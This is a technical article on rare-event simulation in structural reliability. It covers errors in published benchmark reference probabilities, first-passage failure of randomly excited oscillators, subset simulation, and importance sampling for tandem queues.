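RP14 has five inputs and is harder to integrate by hand. OpenTURNS estimated its failure probability as 7.71 × 10⁻⁴ from 744 million draws, with a relative error of 0.13%. The listed value is 7.52 × 10⁻³. The listed reliability index, 2.42, corresponds to a probability of about 7.8 × 10⁻³, close to ten times the OpenTURNS estimate. This suggests an error in the power of ten.

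Fekhari and colleagues call a benchmark "worthless" without an accurate reference, yet their 2021 paper prints all three wrong reference values beside estimates that contradict them. For RP31, crude Monte Carlo found 23 failures in 10,000 draws, where the reference implied about two. Importance sampling and subset simulation also gave estimates near 3 × 10⁻³. They say that some problems were too hard for such a small evaluation budget. This explains the many estimates of zero in the same table, but not why three different methods agree on a value 18 times the reference.

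### Probabilities that don't match their reliability indices

Each entry also lists a reliability index, which according to rprepo is calculated from the probability. Anyone can repeat the calculation without knowing g. In four entries, the listed index differs from the recalculated one by more than 0.02.

RP55 lists a failure probability of 0.360 and a reliability index of −0.15, but that index corresponds to a probability of 0.560. The inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and g depends only on their difference, so the probability can be calculated directly. The system fails when the size of the difference is between 0.289 and 0.937, which has probability 0.450, or is at least 1.336, which has probability 0.110. The total is 0.560, so the listed index is right and the listed probability has one wrong digit.

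For RP75, too, the listed index is right and the listed probability is wrong. The index of 2.33 matches the correct probability of 9.82 × 10⁻³, while the listed 1.07 × 10⁻² would give 2.30. RP38 instead lists the wrong index. Its probability of 8.10 × 10⁻³ agrees with OpenTURNS's simulation to within 1% and implies an index of 2.40, but the entry has 2.48.

The discrepancy in RP202, the finite-element problem with 225 inputs, can't be settled this way. Its listed probability, 6.03 × 10⁻⁵, corresponds to a reliability index of 3.84. But the listed index is 3.43, which corresponds to a probability five times higher, 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. The problem has two limit-state functions, so the two numbers may describe different failure events. OTBenchmark omits the problem, so it can't be used to check either number. Running the published code a hundred thousand times would probably settle the question, since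 it should produce about 6 failures if the listed probability applies and 30 if the listed index does.

The check can miss large errors. RP31's index agrees with its listed probability to within about 0.01, although that probability is 18 times too low.

### Corrections

The rprepo repository is online in two versions, "latest" and "dev". Both give the same probabilities and indices, including the same errors, but they cite different literature, so a reader tracing a doubtful number to its origin would look in different places. The dev version credits RP75, RP107 and RP111 to a 2004 work by Schuëller, while the latest version credits them to Waarts, to Engelund and Rackwitz, and to a 2019 work by Breitung.

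The printed formulas can also be wrong. In RP38, one factor has X₂³ in the numerator and 2X₂³ in the denominator, so X₂ cancels out. The stress term is then about 22 at average inputs, against a limit of 155,900, so anyone who programs the formula as printed will get a failure probability of practically zero. Putting X₃³ in the denominator instead raises the stress to about 52,000, which makes a failure probability near 1% plausible. OpenTURNS's simulated value shows that its code does not contain the misprint.

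Most of the corrections have come from OTBenchmark. By 2021, Fekhari and colleagues had changed only the reference value for RP55. The package has since also replaced the values for RP8, RP14, RP22, RP25, RP28, RP31, RP35 and RP75. For RP14, an estimate of 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ almost exactly matches the current reference value but differs from the 2021 value by a factor of ten.

### How many draws a reference needs

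The three errors in the table that OTBenchmark has not corrected are all in problems with a failure probability below one in a million. The reason is the cost of checking them. By the error formula for crude Monte Carlo, n draws give a reference with relative error δ if the expected number of failures is

np ≈ 1/δ²

Reducing the error to 1% requires 10,000 failures, which takes 10¹¹ draws at p = 10⁻⁷. OpenTURNS's *Compute reference probabilities with Monte-Carlo* gives a rule of thumb of 10^(m+2) draws for p = 10⁻ᵐ, but that is enough only for a 10% error, or about one correct digit. Each further digit takes a hundred times as many draws.

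OpenTURNS's five-minute run of RP107 made 523 million draws and produced 144 failures, so the relative error was 8%, far too large to detect a 1.9% mistake. Reducing the error to 1% would take 35 billion draws, or between five and six hours at the same speed, which is practical for a calculation that needs doing only once. But for RP202, if its listed probability is right and each draw takes one second, reaching a 1% error would take more than five years on one processor.

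A faster method can provide the extra digits. For RP107, importance sampling centred on the design point needs about 57,000 draws for a 1% error. But if the faster method misses a failure region, the reference will be wrong and will still agree with any tested method that misses the same region. A moderately long crude Monte Carlo run is a good check. If its estimate agrees with the faster method's to within a few per cent, any region the faster method missed must have a small probability by comparison. Numerical integration is better still when there are only a few inputs, as in RP75 and RP111.

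### How accurate a reference must be

Suppose one method returns the true probability p, another returns p(1 + d), and the reference is p(1 + b), with b and d both positive. The exact method then appears to be wrong by b and the other by |d − b|, so the less accurate method scores better whenever b is more than d/2. This is why the exact answer scored worse on RP107, where d is 2.2% and b is 1.9%.

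The reference error should therefore be less than half the smallest difference the comparison is meant to detect. If the reference comes from simulation, its error is random and could easily reach two standard errors, so its standard error should be at most a quarter of that difference. A reference with a 1% standard error can be used to distinguish methods that differ by about 4%.

A small error in the reference hardly matters for rougher comparisons. If a method's results scatter by 10% from run to run, the error in RP107 raises the method's apparent root-mean-square error only to 10.2% and changes the reliability index by a negligible 0.004. The reference must be more accurate when many runs are averaged. The mean of 100 such runs has a standard error of 1%, so the error in RP75's reference would make an unbiased method appear biased by about nine standard errors.

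### What to publish with a reference

Most of these mistakes would have been easier to find if each entry had included a description of how its value was obtained. For the four-branch function, the Engineering Risk Analysis Group's reference value is 1.7% above the one OTBenchmark now uses, and OTBenchmark's 2021 value, 2.186 × 10⁻³, is 1.7% below it. The group states its sample size, so a reader can see that its discrepancy is less than one standard error. Fekhari and colleagues describe their methods only for the collection as a whole, so the 2021 value could be a noisy estimate or a mistake.

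A reference probability should therefore be published with the method used to compute it and its standard error, or a numerical tolerance if it comes from integration. It also needs working code for g and the input distributions, because formulas get misprinted and, as Fekhari and colleagues point out, different programs define the parameters of a lognormal distribution differently. A version number and a record of changes would let readers tell which reference an older paper used. When a reference is computed in code, OpenTURNS also requires an automated test that the default settings still give a fixed value. The test catches accidental changes but can't detect an error in the fixed value itself.

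For RP111, such an entry could give the probability as 8.035 × 10⁻⁷, computed by numerical integration of the Bessel density and accurate to the digits shown. It would also include the estimate from 1.55 billion crude Monte Carlo draws, 7.85 × 10⁻⁷ with a standard error of 0.22 × 10⁻⁷, and the version of the code that produced them.

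## How is failure over time tested with a randomly shaken oscillator?

A structure in an earthquake or a storm can fail at any moment, so its limit-state function has to follow the motion over time. The usual benchmark for this is an oscillator, a mass on a spring with some damping, under a random load. It fails if its displacement x leaves the range from −b to b at any time between 0 and T. Beck and Zuev call this the first-passage reliability problem. Au (2001), in *On the Solution of First Excursion Problems by Simulation*, his doctoral thesis at Caltech, uses the name "first excursion problem". The equation of motion is

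x″ + 2ζωx′ + ω²x = w(t)

Here ω is the natural frequency in radians per second and ζ is the damping ratio. The load w is white noise, a random acceleration with equal power at every frequency. The limit-state function is g = b − max|x(t)|, so each evaluation of g requires simulating the whole motion.

The example for this section has a natural frequency of 1 Hz, 5% damping (ζ = 0.05) and a duration of T = 15 s. The oscillator has been shaking long enough at time zero for the displacement to have a constant standard deviation σ, and the threshold b is 5σ. (The figures for this oscillator are the author's own arithmetic.)

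A computer can't sample continuous noise, so the analyst divides it into short time steps. With a step Δt of 0.01 s, the acceleration in step k is √(2πS/Δt) Uₖ, where S is the spectral density of the noise and the Uₖ are independent standard normal variables. This gives 1,500 inputs, plus two for the initial displacement and velocity. The analyst can also add up sine and cosine waves with random normal amplitudes. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017) does this with 100 frequencies, which gives 200 inputs. Such a load repeats, here every 13.3 s, so it suits the 10 s of motion in that test but not a much longer one.

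Bucher and Macke (2002) write in *Time-variant reliability* that no exact solutions are known for first-passage failure of randomly excited systems. The oscillator therefore has no known exact formula to use as a reference, even with a linear spring. There are good approximations, and the linear case also has a very efficient simulation method.

### Crossing rates and clumps

The oldest approximation uses a formula that the engineer S. O. Rice derived in the 1940s. It gives the average rate at which a random signal rises through a fixed level. For the linear oscillator under white noise, the rate of upward crossings of b is

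ν = (ω/2π) exp(−b²/2σ²)

With b = 5σ and a frequency of 1 Hz, ν is exp(−12.5) = 3.73 × 10⁻⁶ per second. Downward crossings of −b are equally frequent, so the expected number of crossings in 15 s is 30 × 3.73 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.12 × 10⁻⁴. If crossings were independent, the failure probability would be 1 − exp(−1.12 × 10⁻⁴), which is also 1.12 × 10⁻⁴ to three digits.

Crossings are not independent, because a lightly damped oscillator loses energy slowly. A peak that crosses the 5σ threshold typically reaches about 5.2σ. Half a cycle later, damping alone would leave the mass at −4.4σ, but new noise scatters its position by about 0.5σ, so it passes −5σ about one time in seven. More crossings can follow in later half-cycles, so crossings come in clumps. Rice's formula counts every crossing, but the oscillator fails only once per clump, so the formula overestimates the failure probability.

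The engineer Erik Vanmarcke published a correction in 1975 that uses the envelope of the motion, a smooth curve through its successive peaks. Each time the envelope rises above b, the displacement can cross b or −b several times, which makes a clump. It can also fall back before the next peak arrives, in which case there is no crossing at all. Vanmarcke estimated how often each of these happens and multiplied the crossing rate by

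1 − exp(−√(π/2) · q · b/σ)

apart from a second factor that is practically 1 at high thresholds. The number q measures the bandwidth of the motion. It is close to 0 if the motion is nearly a pure sine wave and rises towards 1 as more frequencies contribute. For 5% damping q is 0.246, the correction is 0.785, and the failure probability is 8.8 × 10⁻⁵. For 1% damping q is only 0.112, and the correction falls to 0.505, which means that crossings come in clumps of about two.

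Vanmarcke also proposed replacing q with q^1.2 to fit simulations better. That lowers the estimate for the 5% oscillator to 7.7 × 10⁻⁵. A rough count of the follow-on crossings puts the true value near 9 × 10⁻⁵, closer to the estimate without the exponent. The two estimates differ by more than 10%, so neither is accurate enough to serve as a reference probability.

### Failure as a union of half-spaces

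For a linear spring, the displacement at any instant is a weighted sum of the normal inputs. The weights come from the impulse response, the motion that follows a single sharp push. The inputs that make the displacement at least b at time tᵢ therefore satisfy a linear inequality and form a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. As in the rod problem, the exact probability is Φ(−βᵢ), where βᵢ is the threshold b divided by the standard deviation of the displacement at tᵢ. In the example, βᵢ is 5 at every instant.

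The oscillator fails if the inputs lie in any of these half-spaces. The 1,500 instants and two thresholds give 3,000 half-spaces, each with probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Au and Beck (2001), in *First Excursion Probabilities for Linear Systems by Very Efficient Importance Sampling*, call them elementary failure regions and attribute the problem's difficulty to their overlap. FORM counts only one half-space and gives 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, about 300 times too low. Adding all 3,000 probabilities gives 8.6 × 10⁻⁴, nearly ten times too high, because one large swing keeps the displacement above b for several steps and is counted at each one.

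Au and Beck's importance sampler removes this double counting. Write Pᵢ for the probability of half-space i and P₊ for the sum of all the Pᵢ. Each draw takes three steps:

1. Pick half-space i with probability Pᵢ/P₊.
2. Draw all the inputs from the standard normal distribution, then replace their component perpendicular to the boundary of half-space i with a normal value conditioned to exceed βᵢ. The draw now lies inside the half-space.
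3. Simulate the motion and count the half-spaces N that contain the draw, which is the number of instants at which |x| is at least b.

The likelihood ratio follows directly. Let φ(u) be the original density of the inputs u. Within half-space i the sampler's density is φ(u)/Pᵢ, and it picks that half-space with probability Pᵢ/P₊. The two factors of Pᵢ cancel, so each half-space that contains u contributes φ(u)/P₊. The total density is

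q(u) = N(u) φ(u) / P₊

The likelihood ratio φ(u)/q(u) is therefore P₊/N(u). Every draw is a failure, so the estimate of the failure probability is P₊ times the average of 1/N.

This estimator has none of the weaknesses of the sampler for the mechanical fuse. It can't miss a failure region, because the list of half-spaces is complete. Its weights also can't exceed P₊. It accounts for clumps, because a draw whose motion crosses the threshold three times has a larger N and so a smaller weight.

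If each swing past the threshold is treated as a single parabolic arc, the relative variance of one draw is π/2 − 1, or about 0.57. The method then needs about 57 draws for a 10% relative error and 5,700 for 1%, although clumps of swings raise both numbers somewhat. A 1% reference for this oscillator therefore takes seconds on an ordinary computer. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 1.1 million draws for a 10% error and 110 million for 1%.

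| Method | Failure probability for b = 5σ |
|---|---|
| FORM, one design point | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sum over all half-spaces | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rice's crossing rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Vanmarcke's correction | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Vanmarcke's correction with q^1.2 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The sampler's relative error goes to zero as the threshold rises, provided that the time steps stay the same. Swings past a very high threshold are so short that they usually cover only one instant, so N is nearly always 1 and every weight is close to P₊. This property is stronger than bounded relative error. *Efficient Simulation for Tail Probabilities of Gaussian Random Fields* (Adler, Blanchet and Liu) obtains it for an importance sampler for the maximum of finitely many jointly normal variables. That method also produces draws conditional on the rare event. The half-space sampler can do the same if the analyst keeps each draw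 with probability 1/N, which cancels the N in its density and leaves the original distribution restricted to failure.

A reference value computed this way depends on the time step. Checking the displacement every 0.01 s misses about 0.4% of the failures that occur in continuous time, while checking every 0.05 s misses roughly 10%. The failure probability is also very sensitive to the oscillator's properties. With the load and b held fixed, Rice's formula implies that 1% more damping lowers the probability by 12%, and a 1% higher frequency lowers it by 31%. If a benchmark description rounds the frequency to two digits, the failure probability may be uncertain by more than 10%.

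### Subset simulation step by step

The half-space sampler needs a linear system and a normal load. For other systems, Au and Beck proposed subset simulation in a second paper of 2001, *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*. It treats the simulation as a black box that takes the inputs and returns the peak displacement. A common version uses 1,000 draws per level and levels of one tenth. On the example oscillator it works as follows:

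1. Draw 1,000 input vectors from the original distribution, simulate each, and rank them by peak displacement.
2. Set the first level b₁ so that 100 of the 1,000 peaks exceed it. The estimated probability of exceeding b₁ is then 0.1.
3. Use each of those 100 vectors to start a Markov chain, a sequence in which each vector is a random modification of the one before. Nine modifications per chain bring the total back to 1,000 vectors, all with peaks above b₁.
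4. Rank the new peaks, set b₂ so that 100 of them exceed it, and repeat until the next level would be at or above b.
5. Count the share of the last 1,000 vectors that exceed b itself, and multiply it by 0.1 for each level passed.

Vanmarcke's formula predicts levels near 3.2σ, 3.9σ, 4.5σ and 4.97σ. About nine tenths of the final vectors should then exceed 5σ, giving a failure probability estimate of 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 9 × 10⁻⁵. The run takes 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 simulations.

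The third step is the difficult one, because the chain has to follow the original distribution restricted to peaks above the current level. The standard Metropolis algorithm proposes a random move of the whole vector and accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old, capped at 1. This fails with 1,502 inputs. If every input moves by a random amount with standard deviation 0.5, the squared length of the vector grows by about 375 on average, so a typical density ratio is around exp(−188) and the chain would practically never move.

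Au and Beck instead apply the Metropolis rule to each input separately. Some inputs take their proposed values and the rest keep their old ones, and the resulting vector almost always differs from the last. The computer then simulates the motion once. If the peak is still above the current level, the chain moves to the new vector; otherwise it repeats the old one. The typical change no longer shrinks sharply as the number of inputs grows, so Au and Beck describe the method as robust to the number of uncertain parameters.

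They first tested it on a linear oscillator under white noise and on a five-storey building under an uncertain earthquake load. The building was hysteretic, meaning that its frame yields and its stiffness depends on how it has moved before. The linear oscillator allows a comparison with an accurate reference, while the building shows whether the method still runs when the half-space sampler no longer applies.

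Subset simulation's generality comes with lower accuracy. By Beck and Zuev's error formula, the run of 4,600 simulations has a relative error of roughly 35%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 59,000 simulations. Crude Monte Carlo would need 19 times as many for the same error, while the half-space sampler would need several hundred times fewer. The advantage over crude Monte Carlo grows for rarer failures, because subset simulation's relative error for a given number of draws increases with ln(1/p) rather than √(1/p). When p falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, subset simulation needs about four times as many draws to keep the same relative error, and crude Monte Carlo needs ten thousand times as many.

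Beck and Zuev write that standard importance sampling is not efficient for first-passage problems. The half-space sampler is an exception because the linear oscillator's 3,000 design points are all known in advance. For a nonlinear system with 1,500 inputs, finding even one design point may take many simulations.

Many researchers have tried to improve the Markov chain. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* replaces the separate moves with trajectories that follow simulated mechanics, and tests both versions on a linear oscillator with a period of 0.34 s and three thresholds. The Hamiltonian version was noticeably more efficient at low probabilities, whereas Beck and Zuev had described the gains from earlier variants as modest, if any. The 2017 paper's reference probabilities came from a million crude Monte Carlo runs, which give a 10% error at p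 = 10⁻⁴ and are of little use much below that. Since the oscillator was linear, the half-space sampler could have provided far more accurate references with less computation.

The method still requires a lot of computation for large models. *Adaptive Machine Learning-Driven Multi-Fidelity Stratified Sampling for Failure Analysis* (2025) reports that it usually takes several thousand model runs, and that the procedure generally has to be repeated for each limit state. An engineer who wants separate failure probabilities for the drift of each storey and the acceleration of each floor may have to repeat it a dozen times.

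### Nonlinear springs

The simplest nonlinear case is the Duffing oscillator, whose spring stiffens as it stretches. The spring force is ω²(x + εx³/σ²), where σ is still the standard deviation for the linear spring. Under white noise, the long-run probability density of the displacement is exactly proportional to exp(−r²/2 − εr⁴/4), where r = x/σ. Displacement and velocity are independent at any given instant, so the crossing rate also has an exact formula.

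With ε = 0.01, the cubic term adds only 1% to the spring force at one standard deviation but 25% at five. The expected number of crossings of ±5σ in 15 s falls from 1.12 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the tiny probability of starting beyond the threshold gives an upper bound on the failure probability. The bound is higher than the failure probability because crossings still come in clumps. The inputs that cause failure at a given instant also no longer form a half-space, so an accurate reference value has to come from a long simulation.

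A hysteretic oscillator lacks even the exact crossing rate. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses one in which part of the spring force depends on an extra variable z that records the effect of past motion:

mx″ + cx′ + k[αx + (1 − α)x_y z] = f(t)

Here α is the share of the stiffness that never yields, and x_y is the displacement at which yielding begins. The load is white noise built from random waves, and the displacement threshold varies from 0.05 to 0.08. The reference probabilities come from 10¹⁰ crude Monte Carlo samples, enough for a 1% error at p = 10⁻⁶ and a 10% error at p = 10⁻⁸. Few groups could run a finite-element model that many times, but a single oscillator takes little computation to simulate.

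The paper uses the oscillator to test its importance sampler, which has no prior knowledge of the failure region. It compares the sampler with ICE-vMFNM, an existing method that fits a mixture of distributions to the failure region in stages. The two were about equally accurate in the first setting, and the new sampler had roughly half the relative error in the others. The reference values are precise enough that benchmark errors are unlikely to explain a difference of that size.

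Some problems with "oscillator" in their name do not test first passage. *Enhanced sequential directional importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (2024) includes a "nonlinear oscillator" with two masses under white noise, but its limit-state function is a closed formula. The eight lognormal inputs are the masses, stiffnesses, damping ratios, spring strength and noise intensity. The formula takes the peak force in the second spring to be three times the force's standard deviation, so it needs no simulated motion and has no time limit T. The reference probability of 4.42 × 10⁻⁵, from 10⁸ samples, has a good relative error of 1.5%, but success on this problem does not show that a method can handle 1,500 noise inputs.

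### Recent tests on linear oscillators

Researchers still use the linear oscillator, often for harder problems than estimating the failure probability. A designer may also want to know how quickly that probability changes with stiffness or damping. *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability* (2025) estimates these sensitivities for a 2 Hz oscillator with 5% damping over 20 s, at four thresholds between 0.013 and 0.020 m, and compares its method and an existing importance sampler with reference solutions. If the paper's noise intensity is the usual two-sided spectral density, Rice's formula gives failure probabilities between about 5 × 10⁻³ and 8 × 10⁻⁹ (author's arithmetic). Raising the threshold by about half would then make failure more than half a million times rarer, so one oscillator can test a method over nearly the whole range of probabilities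 of interest.

A follow-up, *First-passage reliability sensitivity analysis of linear systems subjected to non-Gaussian wind excitations* (2026), changes the load instead of the spring. Wind force depends on the square of wind speed, so normally distributed fluctuations in speed produce a load with a squared term. The oscillator is still linear, but its displacement is no longer a weighted sum of normal inputs, so the planes become curved surfaces. The estimated failure probability rose with the degree of non-Gaussianity, and leaving out the squared term could make the estimate significantly too low.

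The sampler for this problem still picks one elementary failure region at a time, but the exact probabilities Φ(−βᵢ) are no longer available for choosing among them. The paper compares probabilities estimated by a small simulation with first-order approximations, and favors the approximations because they have no sampling noise. The approximations only set how often each region is sampled, so errors in them make the estimate noisier without biasing it, as long as the weights use the same approximate probabilities and no important region gets a probability near zero.

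## Why does a theoretically motivated importance sampler fail on two queues in series?

Queues provide a benchmark for failure over time that, unlike the oscillator, has an exact answer. Customers arrive at rate λ and wait for a server that works at rate μ₁. They then queue for a second server, which works at rate μ₂, and leave once it has served them. The service times and the gaps between arrivals are independent and exponentially distributed. Researchers call this model the two-node tandem Jackson network.

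Suppose that a customer has just arrived at an empty system. The failure event is that the total number of customers reaches n before the system empties again, so the limit-state function is n minus the largest total in that period. In a telecommunication network, the customers are data packets and n is the size of a buffer that both queues share. Kroese and Nicola, in *Efficient simulation of a tandem Jackson network*, call the model a convenient reference for testing rare-event methods. The example below uses λ = 0.1 and μ₁ = μ₂ = 0.45, as did Dupuis, Sezer and Wang (2007), in *Dynamic importance sampling for queueing networks*. The unit of time makes the three rates add up to 1. (The worked figures for the queues are the author's own arithmetic.)

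### The exact answer

Because exponential times have no memory, the two queue lengths i and j describe the system completely. Let h(i, j) be the probability of reaching n before emptying from that state. Then h is 1 when i + j = n, and h(0, 0) = 0. When both servers are busy, the next event is an arrival with probability λ, a service at the first server with probability μ₁, or a service at the second with probability μ₂, so

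h(i, j) = λ h(i+1, j) + μ₁ h(i−1, j+1) + μ₂ h(i, j−1)

If a server is idle, its term disappears and the other two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. For n = 2, an arrival from state (0, 1) comes before a departure with probability 0.1/0.55 = 2/11, so h(0, 1) = 2/11. From (1, 0), either an arrival brings the total to 2, with probability 2/11, or the customer moves to the second queue, giving state (0, 1). Therefore h(1, 0) = 2/11 + (9/11)(2/11) ≈ 0.33.

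With n = 20 there are 231 states. The buffer is full in 21 of them and the system is empty in one, which leaves 209 linear equations in 209 unknowns. Dupuis and colleagues solved them and obtained a failure probability of 6.0 × 10⁻¹². They also give 2.63 × 10⁻¹⁸ for n = 30, 1.03 × 10⁻²⁴ for n = 40 and 3.80 × 10⁻³¹ for n = 50. All four are within about 1% of 3.5n(2/9)ⁿ, so adding one to n makes failure roughly 4.5 times rarer. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 1.7 × 10¹³ runs for a 10% error at n = 20.

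### The likeliest way to overflow

Large deviations theory studies how fast small probabilities shrink and how rare events come about. Its main practical lesson is that when a rare event happens, it nearly always happens in the least unlikely way. An importance sampler should therefore imitate that way.

When a single queue with arrival rate λ and service rate μ becomes very long, it most likely does so by behaving for a while as if the two rates were swapped. With λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.45, each extra customer then multiplies the probability by 0.22. If the queue grows through faster arrivals alone, with the server working normally, the factor is about 0.08, which makes growth by 20 customers hundreds of millions of times less likely.

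The obvious sampler for a single queue swaps the arrival rate λ and the service rate μ. Each arrival then multiplies the likelihood ratio by λ/μ, and each service multiplies it by μ/λ. A run that starts with one customer and reaches n has exactly n − 1 more arrivals than services, so its weight is (λ/μ)ⁿ⁻¹ regardless of its path. The only remaining randomness is whether the run reaches n, which happens with probability 7/9 here. About 29 runs therefore give a 10% relative error whether n is 20 or 2,000, so the sampler has bounded relative error. *On state-independent importance sampling for the GI|GI|1 tandem queue* credits John Sadowsky with proving that the corresponding sampler is efficient for single queues with general arrival and service times, under mild conditions.

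Parekh and Walrand proposed the natural extension to networks in a 1989 paper, *A quick simulation method for excessive backlogs in networks of queues*. For two queues in series, their sampler swaps the arrival rate λ with the smaller of the two service rates, μ₁ and μ₂. The failure probability does not depend on the order of the servers, so we can take μ₂ to be the smaller. As Dupuis and colleagues recount, the logarithm of the failure probability falls by ln(μ₂/λ) per customer, as it does for the slower queue alone. The swap therefore seems well justified, and it did well in experiments over a certain range of rates, although Parekh and Walrand noted poor results in some cases.

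### What happens when the second queue is empty

Under the swapped rates, customers arrive at rate μ₂, the first server still works at rate μ₁, and the second works at rate λ. The likelihood ratio changes at each step as follows:

| Next event | Second queue occupied | Second queue empty |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | λ/μ₂ = 0.222 | 0.364 |
| Service at the first server | 1 | 1.636 |
| Service at the second server | μ₂/λ = 4.5 | – |

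The entries in the last column are larger because the second server is idle. The possible events then have a total rate of λ + μ₁ = 0.55 in the real system but μ₂ + μ₁ = 0.9 in the sampler. Dividing each rate by its total gives the probability of the next event, so both weights gain an extra factor of

(μ₁ + μ₂)/(λ + μ₁) = 0.9/0.55 = 1.636

There is no such factor when only the first queue is empty, because the total rate is then λ + μ₂ in both systems. The weight of a run that reaches n is therefore

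(λ/μ₂)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1.636ᴮ

where B is the number of steps the run takes from states in which the second queue is empty and the first is not. In a single queue the weight was constant. Here it grows exponentially with B.

With equal service rates, this is harmful because overflowing systems often spend time in those states. When the total reaches n, the first queue is about equally likely to hold any number of customers from 1 to n. If it holds many, the first queue usually grew while the second stayed nearly empty, and the second began to grow only afterwards. While the first queue grows, customers arrive at rate 0.45 and the first server works at rate 0.1, so the second server is idle 7/9 of the time. The system takes about 1.2 boundary steps (steps that count towards B) for each customer the first queue gains.

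When n = 50, histories in which the first queue reaches 40 before the second grows have at least about 49 boundary steps, and they account for roughly a fifth of the failure probability. The sampler produces a history with that many boundary steps less than once in a billion draws. If one appeared among 20,000 draws, its weight of 3 × 10⁻²² would raise the estimate to about 40,000 times the true value.

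In practice none will appear. With 20,000 draws, the sampler reliably covers only histories in which the first queue peaks below about 17 customers. For n = 50 these account for roughly a third of the failure probability, so the estimate is typically about a third of the true value, with a reported error of perhaps 10 to 20%. Two million draws would raise the limit only to about 25, half of n. This fits the rule from Choi and Glynn that the required sample size is the exponential of a relative entropy, which here increases by about 0.6 for each customer in the first queue. At n = 20 the same 20,000 draws would capture most of the probability, so a test on a small buffer could easily miss the problem.

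The variance is infinite for every n, which is worse than the typical behaviour suggests. Dupuis and colleagues simulate the queues slightly differently, letting an idle server complete a "fictitious" service that changes nothing. While the second queue is empty, such a service has probability 0.45 per step in the real system and 0.1 in the sampler, so each one multiplies the weight by 4.5. A run of k fictitious services contributes (0.1 × 4.5)ᵏ = 0.45ᵏ to the mean of the weights, and these terms have a finite sum. It contributes (0.1 × 4.5²)ᵏ = 2.025ᵏ to the second moment, which therefore diverges because these terms grow without limit as k increases.

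The factor of 1.636 is the average effect of these bursts, since 0.9/(1 − 0.45) = 1.636. A simulation that skips fictitious services replaces each burst with its average and so has less noise, but its variance is still infinite at n = 20.

### When does a fixed swap work?

Glasserman and Kou gave the first rigorous analysis in *Analysis of an importance sampling estimator for tandem queues* (1995). They proved that the swap is logarithmically efficient for some combinations of rates and fails for others, for example when the service rates are nearly equal and the arrival rate is small. Unequal service rates help because overflow is then unlikely to occur through a long first queue. With λ = 0.1, μ₁ = 0.6 and μ₂ = 0.3, each customer in the first queue rather than the second halves the probability of the history, while the boundary steps raise its weight by only about a quarter, so histories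 with a long first queue add little to the variance.

Pieter-Tjerk de Boer extended the analysis in 2006 and showed that the variance can be infinite, as it is with the rates used here. He also showed that no other fixed set of rates can be efficient where the swap fails. This is because one fixed set cannot match both phases of a typical overflow. The rates of arrival, first service and second service are effectively 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 while the first queue grows, then 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 while the second queue grows.

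The same weakness occurs outside queueing. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed examples in which a sampler chosen by the same theory has a variance that shrinks more slowly than a naive estimator's as the event becomes rarer. Large deviations theory identifies the most likely way for the event to happen, but the variance of an importance sampler also depends on unlikely ways, because the square of a huge weight can outweigh a tiny probability. Correctly identifying the most likely way therefore doesn't prove that a sampler based on it is efficient.

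*Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) addresses these counterexamples by mixing several sampling distributions instead of using one. The half-space sampler for the oscillator works on the same principle.

### Rates that depend on the state

Dupuis and colleagues keep the swap but change the rates near the boundary. Their sampler uses three sets of rates, shown here for the example:

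| State of the system | Arrivals | First server | Second server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second queue well occupied | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Second queue empty or nearly so | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Whole system nearly empty | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The middle row swaps the arrival rate with the first server's rate, which reproduces the phase in which the first queue grows. It also removes the extra factor, because the possible events when the second queue is empty have a total rate of 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, the same as in the real system.

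We can check such a sampler without simulation. We assign each state (i, j) a number V(i, j) as a proposed upper bound on the second moment of the weight of a run starting there. The bound is valid if V is at least 1 whenever the buffer is full and if, at every other state, the average of (step weight)² × V(next state) is at most V(current state).

For the plain swap, the natural choice is V = (2/9)^(2(n−i−j)), which shrinks at the same rate as the squared probability. When both servers are busy, the three possible events contribute 0.45V, 0.45V and 0.1V. These add up to V, so the condition holds exactly. When the second queue is empty, a fictitious service contributes 2.025V instead of 0.1V, which raises the total to 2.925V, and the condition fails badly.

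For the middle row of the table, we can use V = (2/9)^(2(n−i)), which doesn't depend on the second queue. The total is then 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.45 = 1, whether or not the second queue is empty. But when the buffer is full, this V is less than 1 unless every customer is in the first queue, so the middle row can't replace the swap everywhere. Dupuis and colleagues combine the limits and choose among the three sets of rates at random, with probabilities that change smoothly from state to state.

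They derive the method from a game between two players, where one chooses the sampler's rates and the other chooses paths that make its variance large. The conditions on V correspond to what they call a subsolution of the game's equation. The function for the plain swap satisfies that equation in the interior and has the best possible value at the starting point, but has the wrong slope along the edge where the second queue is empty.

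A parameter ε controls the smoothing. For n = 20 and ε = 0.02, the transition is almost abrupt. When the second queue is empty and the first is not, the sampler uses the middle row about 98% of the time or slightly less. When the second queue has one customer, it mostly uses the plain swap, unless the whole system is nearly empty. For n = 50, the boundary zone is wider and includes states with one customer in the second queue.

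The results agree with the exact answers. At n = 20, Dupuis and colleagues made six estimates of 20,000 runs each, two for each of three values of ε. The estimates ranged from 5.5 to 6.3 × 10⁻¹², and all six 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Larger buffers gave similar results:

| n | Exact probability | Estimate from 20,000 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.63 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.73 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.18 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
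| 40 | 1.03 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.05 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.03 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 50 | 3.80 × 10⁻³¹ | 3.75 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.16 × 10⁻³¹ |

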